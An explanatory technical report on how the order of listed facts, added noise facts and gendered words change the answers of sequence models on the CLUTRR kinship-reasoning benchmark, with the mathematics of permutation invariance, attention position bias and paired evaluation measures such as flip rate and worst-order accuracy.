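# How input order, added noise and gender words change the answers of sequence reasoning models

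## The task: working out a relation from a list of facts

Relational reasoning is the task of working out how two things are related from statements about other pairs of things. Machine learning researchers often study it with family relations, because the rules are few and familiar. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models* (Li and Minervini, 2022) gives a typical example. Dorothy went to get ice cream with her brother Michael, and Michael is the father of Donald. How is Dorothy related to Donald? Dorothy is the sister of Donald's father, so she is his aunt.

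The item belongs to CLUTRR (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning), a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from 2019. A neural network can learn to answer such items and still change its answer when nothing relevant has changed. This may happen when the same facts appear in another order, when the input contains a fact the question does not need, or when a gendered word suggests the wrong relation.

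### Facts, chains and two kinds of order

The ice-cream story is built on two facts. A fact is one stated relation between two people, usually written as a triple. The triples here are (Donald, father, Michael), which means "Donald's father is Michael", and (Michael, sister, Dorothy). The query is the pair (Donald, Dorothy), and the answer is one of 22 kinship words. The order of the names in the query matters, according to *Introducing CLUTRR*, a guide from the benchmark's team. For (Dorothy, Donald), the answer would be "nephew".

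The two facts form a chain from Donald through Michael to Dorothy. The chain length, k, is the number of facts a solver must combine, so here k = 2. The longest chains in the published test sets have k = 10.

The listing order is the order in which the facts appear in the input, and it should not affect the answer. The ice-cream story mentions Dorothy and Michael first and Donald last, while the accompanying data record lists Donald's father first, but both describe the same family. A set of k facts has k! possible listing orders, so this item has 2 and a chain of ten facts has 3,628,800.

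The chain order is the order in which the facts link the two people in the query, and changing it can change the answer. For example, "father, sister" leads to an aunt, while "sister, father" leads to one's own father, because siblings in CLUTRR share their parents. A solver can recover the chain order from any listing order by matching names, since a name such as "Michael" ends one fact and begins another. Without the names, the solver sees only "father, sister" and must rely on the listing order to infer the chain order.

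### How CLUTRR builds a story

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, generate each item in four steps, beginning with a family and ending with prose.

The generator first creates a random family. It samples men and women, marries some of them and gives them children, within limits that the user can set. The family is stored as a graph, with people as nodes and relations as labelled edges. The generator then repeatedly applies 16 fixed rules until the graph also includes the grandparent, uncle, aunt and in-law relations that follow from the rest. Each rule combines two relations into one without using gender, so the sibling of a parent is an "uncle or aunt". The gender of the second person in the pair then determines the word. Dorothy, for example, is called an aunt because the generator recorded her as female.

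Next the generator picks one relation from the graph as the target, say (Donald, aunt, Dorothy), and looks for facts that imply it by backward chaining, which works from the conclusion to the premises. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the target and replaces the target with the rule's two premises, here (Donald, father, Michael) and (Michael, sister, Dorothy). It can replace either of these in the same way. Dorothy is Michael's sister if she is his mother's daughter, so with an invented grandmother, Ruth, the generator can replace the second fact with (Michael, mother, Ruth) and (Ruth, daughter, Dorothy), making a chain of three facts.

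Ordinary backward chaining stops once it reaches known facts. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of proving that Rick is Morty's grandparent. The procedure looks for someone who links them and stops when it finds that Rick is Beth's parent and Beth is Morty's parent. CLUTRR's version continues until it has k facts, choosing at random which fact to break up and which rule to use, so the experimenter can set the length of the reasoning in advance.

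The last step turns the facts into prose. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote short stories around one, two or three facts. They were told to mention every given fact and leave out the implied one. They produced 6,016 paraphrases, and Sinha and colleagues kept the 79% that passed a review by other workers. Longer chains have too many combinations to write them all out, so the generator joins short stories together, and a ten-fact story consists of at least four pieces. The workers could tell the facts in any order that suited the story, which is how Dorothy can come before Donald in the ice-cream item.

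The names are chosen at random from a list of 300. Before a network reads the story, a program replaces each name with a randomly chosen placeholder such as "@entity-3". If the team had numbered people by order of appearance, networks could have learned to use the numbers as position markers. The placeholders also hide the gender that a first name reveals, but they don't hide pronouns. In the ice-cream story, only the word "her" shows that Dorothy is female, and the choice between "aunt" and "uncle" depends on it.

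Sinha and colleagues also tested two groups of people. Mechanical Turk workers got 85% right at k = 2 and 77% at k = 3, but only 48%, 42% and 41% at k = 4, 5 and 6. They had 30 minutes but spent an average of 1 minute 23 seconds, so haste probably explains much of the drop. A second group, who were trained and had no time limit, took about six minutes a puzzle with pen and paper and got everything right. Neither group saw stories with noise facts, so these results don't show how noise affects people's accuracy.

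The perfect score is a little surprising, because later work found errors in the data. Sinha, in *LLMs can sanitize annotations!*, reports that some of the crowd-written stories have the roles reversed, with the father written as the son. Sinha first checked 127 one-fact stories that a language model had misread and found 23% of them faulty. One faulty piece is enough to spoil a long story that contains it. Sinha then released a cleaned version, 1.3, but *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) still found 16 faulty items among 400 that its team generated from it. The rules also have small flaws. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports nine short stories from which they derive two different answers. The triples come straight from the generator, so faults in the prose do not affect them, and they are the cleaner material for questions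 about listing order.

### Facts that the answer does not need

A noise fact is a true fact that the solver doesn't need. The generator adds noise facts as a path of one or more facts, and Sinha and colleagues classify them by where the two ends of the path lie relative to the chain. The table adds one path of each type to Donald's family, and all the new people are invented.

| Type of noise | How it attaches to the chain | Example | Shape of the graph |
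|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Both ends lie on the chain | (Michael, mother, Ruth), (Ruth, daughter, Dorothy) | A loop |
| Irrelevant | Exactly one end lies on the chain | (Dorothy, son, Kevin) | A dead-end branch |
| Disconnected | No contact with the chain | (Alice, husband, Peter) | A separate island |

In all three cases k is still 2 and Dorothy is still Donald's aunt. Supporting noise adds a second, longer route through Ruth to the same answer. Irrelevant noise branches off the chain, and a solver that follows it ends at Donald's cousin Kevin, who is not part of the question. Disconnected noise has no link to either Donald or Dorothy.

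Noise also removes a shortcut. In a clean story, every fact belongs to the chain, and the two people in the query are always its ends, so a network could answer correctly without checking which facts are relevant. Once the story contains Kevin or Peter, the network has to select the relevant facts.

In the prose version, the "true" answer can also conflict with the story. In one faulty item in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, the correct label makes Bruno the uncle of a woman called Maryann, but the added noise sentence has Maryann telling "her son Bruno" to bath the dog. An answer marked wrong on this item may be a fair reading of a contradictory story.

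Four of the published data sets are for testing robustness. One is used to train networks on clean stories ("clean-trained" networks), and each of the other three to train them on one type of noise ("noise-trained" networks). Every network is tested on clean stories and all three types of noise, but not at the same lengths. The split table in the *Dataset Card for CLUTRR* lists tests at k = 2 and k = 3 for the type of story a network was trained on, and at k = 3 only for every other type. If a clean-trained network scores lower on noisy stories than on clean ones, part of the gap may come from the longer chains in the noisy tests. Comparing only the k = 3 scores avoids this problem.

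### Three ways of giving the facts to a network

Text models receive the story as prose, so they have to find the relations in the sentences before they can combine them. They often have to reverse the relations too. For example, the ice-cream story describes Michael as Dorothy's brother, while the triple lists Dorothy as Michael's sister. The text models in the 2019 work included recurrent networks and BERT, a pre-trained language model.

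A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At step t it computes

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t),

where x_t is the new symbol, h_(t−1) is the summary so far and f is a function that the network learns. The final summary stands for the whole input. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks with gates, which control how much of the old summary survives each step, and bidirectional versions add a second pass from the end to the beginning.

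Attention instead compares positions in the input directly with one another and forms a weighted average over them, with weights that depend on the contents. The transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, consists largely of stacked attention layers. A large language model given a kinship story in its prompt is also a text model.

The second family skips the prose. Minervini and colleagues wrote each family graph out as a row of triples, which makes it a linearised graph, and gave that row to the same kinds of sequence model. Donald's item becomes six symbols: Donald, father, Michael, Michael, sister, Dorothy. Li and Minervini encode the facts and the query separately, join the two results and let a final layer choose the relation:

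ŷ = softmax(W[emb(F) ‖ emb(Q)])

Here emb(F) and emb(Q) are the vectors for the facts and the query, ‖ joins them end to end, W is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into a probability for each kinship word. The network must compress the facts into one vector without any information about the query. In Donald's record, the triples are listed in chain order. A network trained on such lists can use their order to infer the chain, and its training does not penalize this.

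Graph models get the family graph itself, without any listing order. Each person starts with a vector, and the network updates all the vectors in rounds of message passing. In round r, person i's vector becomes

x_i^(r) = UPDATE(x_i, AGGR over neighbours j of MESSAGE(x_i^(r−1), x_j^(r−1), e_ij)),

where e_ij describes the relation between i and j. MESSAGE computes what i receives from each neighbour, AGGR pools the messages by a sum, a mean or a maximum, and UPDATE forms the new vector. After one round Michael's vector carries something about both Donald and Dorothy, and after two rounds some information about Dorothy has reached Donald. A sum comes out the same whichever term goes first, so the output cannot depend on how somebody once listed the facts. This property is permutation invariance. The graph attention network in the 2019 work adds attention weights, so that some neighbours count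 for more than others. Noise facts are another matter, because they add edges and so change the graph that the model receives.

A text model differs from a graph model in two ways, because it has to read English and it receives the facts in an order. Linearised graphs separate these two differences. They contain the same triples as the graph, with no English to understand, and the main thing they add is the order of the list.

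### Where the question came from

The first version of the benchmark, described in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018), used a different kind of distraction. Its stories consist of template sentences, and for each person in the chain the generator mixes in eight sentences about things like jobs, schools and hobbies, none of which could be mistaken for a link in a family chain. The full 2019 benchmark replaced these with noise made of family relations, which a solver cannot dismiss by topic. The results of its text models were the first in this report to raise the suspicion that extra facts might help models by revealing who is male and who is female.

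In 2020, Minervini and colleagues introduced the linearised graphs as a baseline for their rule-learning method. Li and Minervini then ran recurrent networks, attention models and five kinds of graph model on the benchmark's tests of long chains and noise. In their conclusion, they call sensitivity to input order a "fatal flaw" of the linearised approach, rate the sequence models as less robust than the graph models, and suggest that most models trained with noise may be picking up "linguistic cues (i.e. gender)". Such a cue is spurious when it predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a reliable reason for it.

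CLUTRR is still in use. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) calls it the most popular benchmark for systematic reasoning, but objects that it mainly tests one style of reasoning, following a path from one entity to another. This does limit what kinship results can show about reasoning in general, though a single path makes it easy to distinguish the order in which the facts are listed from their order in the chain. In *Less but Sufficient* (November 2026), Jwa, Oh and colleagues gave current language models 4,361 CLUTRR questions with the facts written as triples. Their alterations to the questions included shuffling the facts and adding 2 to 16 distractors.

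## Why a sequence model can depend on the order of its input

Permutation invariance, which graph models have by design, can be defined exactly. A function f of k inputs is permutation-invariant if

f(x_1, ..., x_k) = f(x_π(1), ..., x_π(k))

for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to k, the form in which *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) states it. In a kinship item the inputs are facts and the output is a kinship word. The condition is strict, since a solver that changes its answer on just one listing of the same facts is not invariant. Invariance is also no guarantee of being right. A solver that always answers "aunt" has it too.

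The answers of recurrent networks and ordinary transformers can depend on the order of the input, partly because of the arithmetic these models use and partly because of how kinship data sets list their facts.

### A running summary changes with the order

The effect already appears in a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Let the state start at h_0 = 0 and follow the rule

h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t.

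Each step halves the previous state and adds the new input, so the final state after three inputs is 0.25·x_1 + 0.5·x_2 + x_3. The inputs 1, 2, 3 produce the states 1, 2.5 and 4.25, while the same inputs in reverse produce 3, 3.5 and 2.75. The six possible orders of these inputs give six different final states.

With 1 in place of 0.5, the network adds its inputs and ends at 6 in every order. A network that reads one item at a time may therefore be sensitive to order or not, depending on the weights it learns in training.

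Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and Globerson (2020) proved in *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models* that a recurrent network is invariant to input order if swapping two successive inputs leaves the state after both unchanged, whatever the state before them. Checking successive inputs is enough because repeated swaps of neighbours can produce any order. For the rule h_t = c·h_(t−1) + x_t, reading a and then b from state s gives c²s + ca + b, while reading b and then a gives c²s + cb + a. The difference is (1 − c)(b − a), which is zero for all inputs only when c = 1. In a linearised graph, each fact takes three steps, so the inputs to swap are whole triples.

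The test applies to the hidden state. If the state depends on input order, the answer may also depend on it, but does not have to. For example, a final layer that answers "aunt" whenever the state exceeds 2 would give the same answer for all six orders above.

### What an order-blind function looks like

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, worked out the general form of an invariant function. If the elements come from a countable universe, one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a function of a set X is invariant exactly when it has the form

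f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the elements x of X, φ turns each element into a number or vector, and ρ computes the output from the total.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove, because a sum is the same in any order. The other half requires a φ whose sums lose no information. For a finite universe, one way is to number all possible facts and let φ turn fact number n into 10^n. A list with facts 0 and 3 then adds up to 1,001, and ρ can tell from the digits exactly which facts are present. Triples made from 300 names and 22 kinship words form a finite universe, so a solver of this form, which ignores order, exists for CLUTRR. But the theorem doesn't help to find that solver, and ρ would have to do all the work of linking Donald to Dorothy.

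For elements that vary continuously, Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) states this version for sets of N real numbers, for which a total with N components is enough.

Building a sum into a network helps on some tasks where order is irrelevant and hurts on others. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up at most ten digits and tested them on as many as 100. Their sum-based network stayed much more accurate than an LSTM or a GRU. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues ran a similar test with parity, the question of whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Their recurrent network learned the correct rule from lists of up to ten digits and applied it to lists of up to 100, but the sum-based network failed. A recurrent network can compute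 parity with three hidden neurons, because it only needs a state that flips whenever it reads a one. A sum-based network has to tell odd totals from even totals after adding, which takes more neurons as the list grows.

A recurrent network can represent a function that does not depend on the order of its input, sometimes very compactly. But Cohen-Karlik and colleagues point out that a network trained on data is not guaranteed to learn such a function.

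### The left-to-right shortcut

Kinship relations do not commute, meaning that the result depends on which relation comes first. The rule list in Li and Minervini contains several pairs that show this:

| Chain order | Result | Swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| father, sister | aunt | sister, father | father |
| son, sister | daughter | sister, son | nephew |
| son, wife | daughter-in-law | wife, son | son |

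Suppose every training example lists its facts in chain order. A network can then combine the first relation with the second, combine the result with the third, and so on, without using the names. This left-to-right rule gives the right answer on every training example, so its training loss is no higher than that of a network that matches names properly.

A story from Sinha and colleagues shows what happens when the order of the facts changes. Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. In chain order, starting from Brett, the facts are (Brett, son, Frank), (Frank, brother, Boyd) and (Boyd, son, Jim). Reading from left to right, we can combine the first two facts to infer that Boyd is Brett's son, then add the third to get the correct answer, that Jim is Brett's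 grandson.

If the brother fact comes first, the relations read "brother, son, son". A brother's son is a nephew, and the CLUTRR rules have no term for a nephew's son, so the method gives no answer. If the brother fact comes last, the relations read "son, son, brother". A son's son is a grandson, and a grandson's brother is also a grandson, so the method gives the right answer by luck. Four of the six listings give "grandson" and two give no answer. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut can get many reordered items right, so a good score on one reshuffled test set doesn't rule out the shortcut.

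The shortcut also needs little memory. At each step the network has to carry forward one of 22 kinship words, which takes less than five bits. A solver that matches names may have to hold every fact until the end. With 300 possible names, a triple takes about 21 bits, so ten facts take roughly 200. A hidden state with hundreds of numbers has room for that, so storage alone doesn't prevent the network from using the general method, which is probably just harder to learn.

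The left-to-right rule uses the same step for the second fact as for the tenth, which would fit Li and Minervini's finding that recurrent networks did better than graph models on chains longer than those in training. High scores on lists in chain order don't show that a model uses this rule, because name matching would also produce them.

### Facts may change places, words may not

A network that ignored word order altogether would give the same answer however the facts were ordered, but it would be unable to do the task. One example is a bag of word embeddings, which gives each word a vector and pools the vectors without recording their positions.

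In one family of three people, A, B and C, the facts are (A, father, B) and (B, sister, C), so C is A's aunt. In another, the facts are (A, sister, B) and (B, father, C), so C is A's father. Both lists contain A once, B twice, C once, "father" once and "sister" once. The two bags and the two queries are identical, so the network must give the same answer for both families. It cannot even distinguish "A's father is B" from "B's father is A". As expected, the bag-of-embeddings model in Li and Minervini scored poorly, even on clean chains.

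The six symbols of a two-fact item have 360 distinct arrangements, since one name occurs twice, but only two of them leave both facts intact. The task requires invariance only between these two. In the Deep Sets formula, x therefore has to be a whole triple, and φ has to encode who has which role. The sum then depends on the order inside each fact but not on the order of the facts.

Even whole facts can't be safely reordered when their order carries information. Wu, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Is Not Static*, argue this using reports of storms approaching ports, where a forecast worsens, a gale warning follows and the port closes. They prove that no permutation-invariant method of retrieving evidence is sufficient when the answer depends on the order of events. If each report is dated, however, the reports can be shuffled safely because the dates preserve the order. Kinship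 triples don't need dates, because Michael is Donald's father whichever fact comes first.

### Storing facts before the question arrives

Recurrent networks that encode the facts without access to the query, as Li and Minervini's do, have to store everything that might be relevant to it. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in recurrent language models, which process long texts with a fixed amount of memory.

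One analysis of order dependence builds on set disjointness, a standard problem in communication theory. A program reads a set A and then a set B, seeing each element once, and must decide whether the sets share any elements. When B begins, the program must still have all of A in memory, because any element of A could appear in B. The memory it needs therefore depends on the size of the first set, so the problem is easier when the smaller set comes first.

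Researchers tested the effect of order on Based, a recurrent design, by having networks name the element shared by two sets of up to 1,024 elements. Networks that read strictly from left to right were more accurate when the shorter set came first, and this difference tended to be larger when the hidden state was small. A version that could process the whole input at once was less sensitive to the order.

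In question answering, the document corresponds to A. A model asked when Galileo moved to Florence needs to keep only one fact from his biography if the question comes first, but all of them if the biography comes first. Arora and colleagues' simplest remedy was to repeat the whole prompt, so that the model reads the document again after seeing the question. This raised scores by an average of 11.0 ± 1.3 points across 16 recurrent language models and six tasks. The models were from 2024 and had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

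Putting the question first would help less with a long kinship chain. Suppose the question is about the two people at the ends of a ten-fact chain, and the list opens with a fact from the middle. That fact mentions neither person, so the network has to store it before there is enough information to determine whether it belongs to the chain or is noise. Chain order avoids this problem because each fact begins with the person who ended the previous one.

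### Attention, position encodings and the causal mask

A transformer's core operation, attention, has no built-in order, and the model does not compress its input into one running summary. An attention layer starts from a matrix X with one row for each token (a word or symbol) and computes three matrices from it, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. It scores every pair of tokens using Q and K, turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the rows of V.

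Now let P be a matrix that reorders the rows of X. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, and the table of scores has its rows and columns reordered in the same way. The weighted averages come out unchanged, in the new order:

SelfAttention(PX) = P·SelfAttention(X).

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that self-attention is permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and does nothing else. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result to a stack of layers, since stacking equivariant layers preserves the property. Averaging the final outputs would make the network invariant, meaning that input order would not change its result.

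This invariance is over tokens, though, so without position information a transformer, like a bag of words, cannot tell "A's father is B" from "B's father is A". The usual solution is a position encoding. Some models add a different vector to the token at each position. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which many current language models use, rotates the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance from the scores. All of these schemes mark the order of tokens within a fact, but they also mark where the fact comes among the other facts.

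*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) recounts a theorem by Yun and colleagues that transformers with distinct position encodings can approximate general functions from sequences to sequences. These include functions that ignore the listing order as well as the left-to-right shortcut, so the architecture doesn't rule out either.

The causal mask also makes a model depend on order. Most large language models generate text one token at a time, and the mask lets each position use only information from itself and earlier positions. According to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), masked attention is no longer equivariant, which is why researchers have been able to train causal transformers without position encoding.

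A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each position takes a plain average of everything it can draw on, and the output is read from the last of three positions. After one layer that position holds (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3, which doesn't depend on the order. But the first position still holds x_1, and the second holds (x_1 + x_2)/2. A second layer averages these three results and gives

(11·x_1 + 5·x_2 + 2·x_3)/18.

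The inputs 1, 2, 3 now yield 1.5, and 3, 2, 1 yield 2.5. The earliest item weighs most because every average includes it. In the small recurrent network above, the latest item weighed most.

In a kinship list, the mask prevents the vectors for an early fact from reflecting a later one. If (Michael, sister, Dorothy) precedes (Donald, father, Michael), the vectors of the first triple cannot contain any information about Donald, however many layers the network has. Arora and colleagues found that repeating the prompt raised the average score of a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters from 47.8 to 57.8, about as much as it helped the recurrent models. The mask may explain this gain, because it prevents the document's vectors from reflecting the question until the second reading. A shortage of memory is an unlikely reason, since a transformer keeps a vector for every token.

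In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) examined whether a causal transformer could avoid depending on input order by first sorting its input into a standard order. They proved that a simplified causal transformer of any depth cannot restore a shuffled list, even when given a description of the shuffle. Undoing any shuffle that changes the order requires moving at least one item to an earlier position, which the causal mask prevents. Without the mask, two layers are enough, and in their experiments removing it raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

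This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper also shows that two layers are enough with the mask in place if some blank "scratch" tokens follow the list, because the model can put the sorted copy there. Alur and colleagues conjecture that written-out reasoning helps language models partly by providing such space. Their model also leaves out the feed-forward layers of real transformers. A kinship solver doesn't have to sort anything in place, since it only needs to produce the answer and its last position can draw on every fact.

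### Position bias in deep transformers

In long prompts, language models often use information near the beginning or end better than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Since 2025, several groups have tried to derive this effect from the models' architecture.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalised the averaging argument above to learned attention weights. They proved that, in a network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share of every later token's context approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this. With an ALiBi-style penalty of m per position, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) positions back. For m = 0.5, that is about 3 positions after 2 layers and 18 after 12.

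Real transformers avoid this collapse onto the first token because they have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so preserve what a position already holds. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections. In its analysis, the causal mask favours early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings with a recency bias favour late ones. In an infinitely deep network, whether the first token takes over depends on the total amount of attention the layers mix in. If that total is finite, later tokens keep some influence. Across 30 combinations of models and data sets, the theory's estimates of each position's influence differed from the measured values by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

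A model can depend on input order even before it is trained. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived how much each input position influences the output of a network with random weights. The resulting curve is U-shaped, high at both ends of the input and low in the middle. A 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens followed the predicted curve closely, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. After ordinary training, the same model still had the U-shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

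A causal transformer does not have to neglect the middle of its input. Chowdhury's formula assumes the nearly uniform attention of an untrained network. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, analysed networks whose weights change during training and concluded that neither the mask nor the residual connections force a U-shape for all weights and all data. They could derive a U-shape only under extra conditions on the trained network.

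Wu and colleagues found in experiments with small attention networks that the training data also matter. Each input held eight labelled items, followed by a query item whose label the network had to retrieve. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more. The U-shape appeared only when the training data always put the match in the first or last position, and only in networks with position encodings.

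These theories describe how much each input influences the output, usually measured by how far the output moves when one input vector changes slightly. Chowdhury explicitly does not equate this influence with accuracy. A kinship model may give the fifth fact little weight and still name the right relation. It may also give all ten facts equal weight but combine them in the wrong order. The left-to-right shortcut produces this error, and no theory of position bias describes it. The mathematics shows that a trained model's answers can depend on the listing order, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

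## How sensitivity to order, noise and cues is measured

Researchers measure a model's sensitivity to order, noise and cues with a paired design. They change one feature of an item, keep the rest and the correct answer fixed, and compare the model's answers to both versions. In the ice-cream item, they could swap the two facts, add Dorothy's son Kevin, or change a gendered word that doesn't affect the answer. Because each item is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between items don't distort the comparison. A single test score can't show whether a model depends on input order, because a model that gets 85% of a test right may fail on the same hard items in every order or on different items after each shuffle.

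### Four measures

Suppose a model answers n items, each in m listing orders. Let a_i(π) be its answer to item i in order π, and let c_i(π) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

mean accuracy = (1/nm) Σ_i Σ_π c_i(π)

worst-order accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i min_π c_i(π)

flip rate = share of pairs of orders (π, σ) of the same item with a_i(π) ≠ a_i(σ)

accuracy drop = accuracy on the original version − accuracy on the changed version

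The second formula takes a minimum, so an item counts only if the model gets it right in every order tested. The table gives invented marks for ten items in four orders.

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
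| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The model gets 34 of 40 answers right, so its mean accuracy is 85%, and its accuracy is at least 80% in every order. But it gets only items 1 to 4 right in all four orders, so its worst-order accuracy is 40%. Each of the other six items has one wrong answer, which differs from the answers in the other three orders. This gives 18 flips among 60 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. The accuracy drop between orders A and B is zero even though two of the ten answers change, because one goes from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right.

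Worst-order accuracy can fall but never rise as the tester tries more orders, so a score from four orders isn't comparable with one from twenty. The flip rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. In kinship tests, it is useful to separate gender errors ("uncle" for "aunt") from relation errors. Some studies of language models summarize the variation across orders as a permutation signal-to-noise ratio.

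### A test with people in a line

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, October 2026) applies the paired design to problems about people standing in a line. Jiang and Zhai argue that a model has a skill only if it answers correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording. A finite test can therefore show that a model lacks the skill but cannot prove that the model has it.

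A program draws a random line of n people and writes n − 1 facts about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". It shuffles the facts and a list of the names, then asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. To make an equivalent second prompt, it inverts some of the facts ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the facts and names. The lines doubled in length from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each of the nine lengths. The invariance score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both prompts, which is one minus the flip rate.

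| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, equivalent | Invariance | Agreement on identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 72.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

All figures are percentages. The two GPT-5 models ran at minimal reasoning effort and the Qwen models ran with thinking mode off, so the table shows answers given with little or no extended reasoning.

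Jiang and Zhai divide the pairs into those with both answers right (R), both wrong (D) and exactly one right (U). The three shares add up to 1, mean accuracy is R + U/2, and for yes-or-no questions invariance is R + D. The accuracies on the two versions don't determine R. GPT-5-mini's were 70% and 72%, so it could have had both answers right in between 42% and 70% of pairs, and the actual figure was 54.6%. Longer lines widened the gap between accuracy and R. At 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original prompts right but both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs.

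When the program replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original prompts fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. The model then answered "yes" to 78% of them, although "no" was correct for half.

The test is easier than it looks because the questions are always about the two ends of the line. The first person is never behind anyone, so one fact that mentions that person is enough to answer the question. Neither failure nor success therefore shows whether a model can combine many facts.

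### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers. A model that ignores order completely and has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each run would have a worst-order accuracy of about 66% with four orders and 12% with twenty. These low scores would look like severe sensitivity to order, even though they came only from random sampling.

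The usual control is to send the identical prompt twice, as in the last column of the table. GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 24.9% of identical prompts and 32.9% of equivalent ones, so most of its apparent sensitivity could be randomness. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 3.6% and 12.1%, which leaves a much larger share that the change of presentation could explain. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives only a rough estimate of the effect of presentation, because Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts, and the new wording may make a model less certain.

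Training can make a model's answers less random without removing the sensitivity. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on relation words other than "in front of" and "behind", then tested it on those two. Its agreement on identical prompts rose from 64.8% to 93.7%, but its invariance rose only from 57.3% to 73.3%, so the gap grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points.

Another option is to make the model always choose the most probable word. Jwa and colleagues did this with seven open models on CLUTRR. Net accuracy then differed by at most 0.5 points between identical prompts sent under two conditions. Shuffling the facts lowered accuracy by 5 to 25 points, which is too large a loss for randomness to explain.

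Both teams checked accuracy differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one answer is right and the other wrong. If b pairs go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the usual statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For GPT-5-mini, b was 278 and c was 314, which gives 2.07. The test therefore finds no reliable difference in accuracy, even though 592 of 1,800 pairs changed. McNemar's test is suitable for an accuracy drop, but a non-significant result does not mean that the model ignores the change.

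### Agreement by default and scores below chance

A model that answers "yes" to everything has perfect invariance. Jiang and Zhai correct for this by estimating how often two unrelated answers would agree. If a model says "yes" with frequency q, the expected agreement is E = q² + (1 − q)², and the corrected score is

κ = (invariance − E) / (1 − E).

At q = 0.9, E is 82%. Qwen3.5-9B had an average κ of 0.00, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4.1, so Qwen3.5-9B's 57.3% invariance was no better than its baseline E. In a separate experiment on the smaller Qwen3-8B, switching off four attention heads (small units within its attention layers) raised invariance from 81% to 93% because the answers depended less on the facts, and it lowered accuracy on both versions.

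A model with no usable information should score near chance, which is about 50% on yes-or-no questions and 4.5% on a choice of 22 kinship words, or 9.1% if the gender is known. If it reliably scores lower, it must be using something in the input that leads it to the wrong answer. For example, a kinship model that scores close to zero when a gendered word is misleading has probably been relying on that word.

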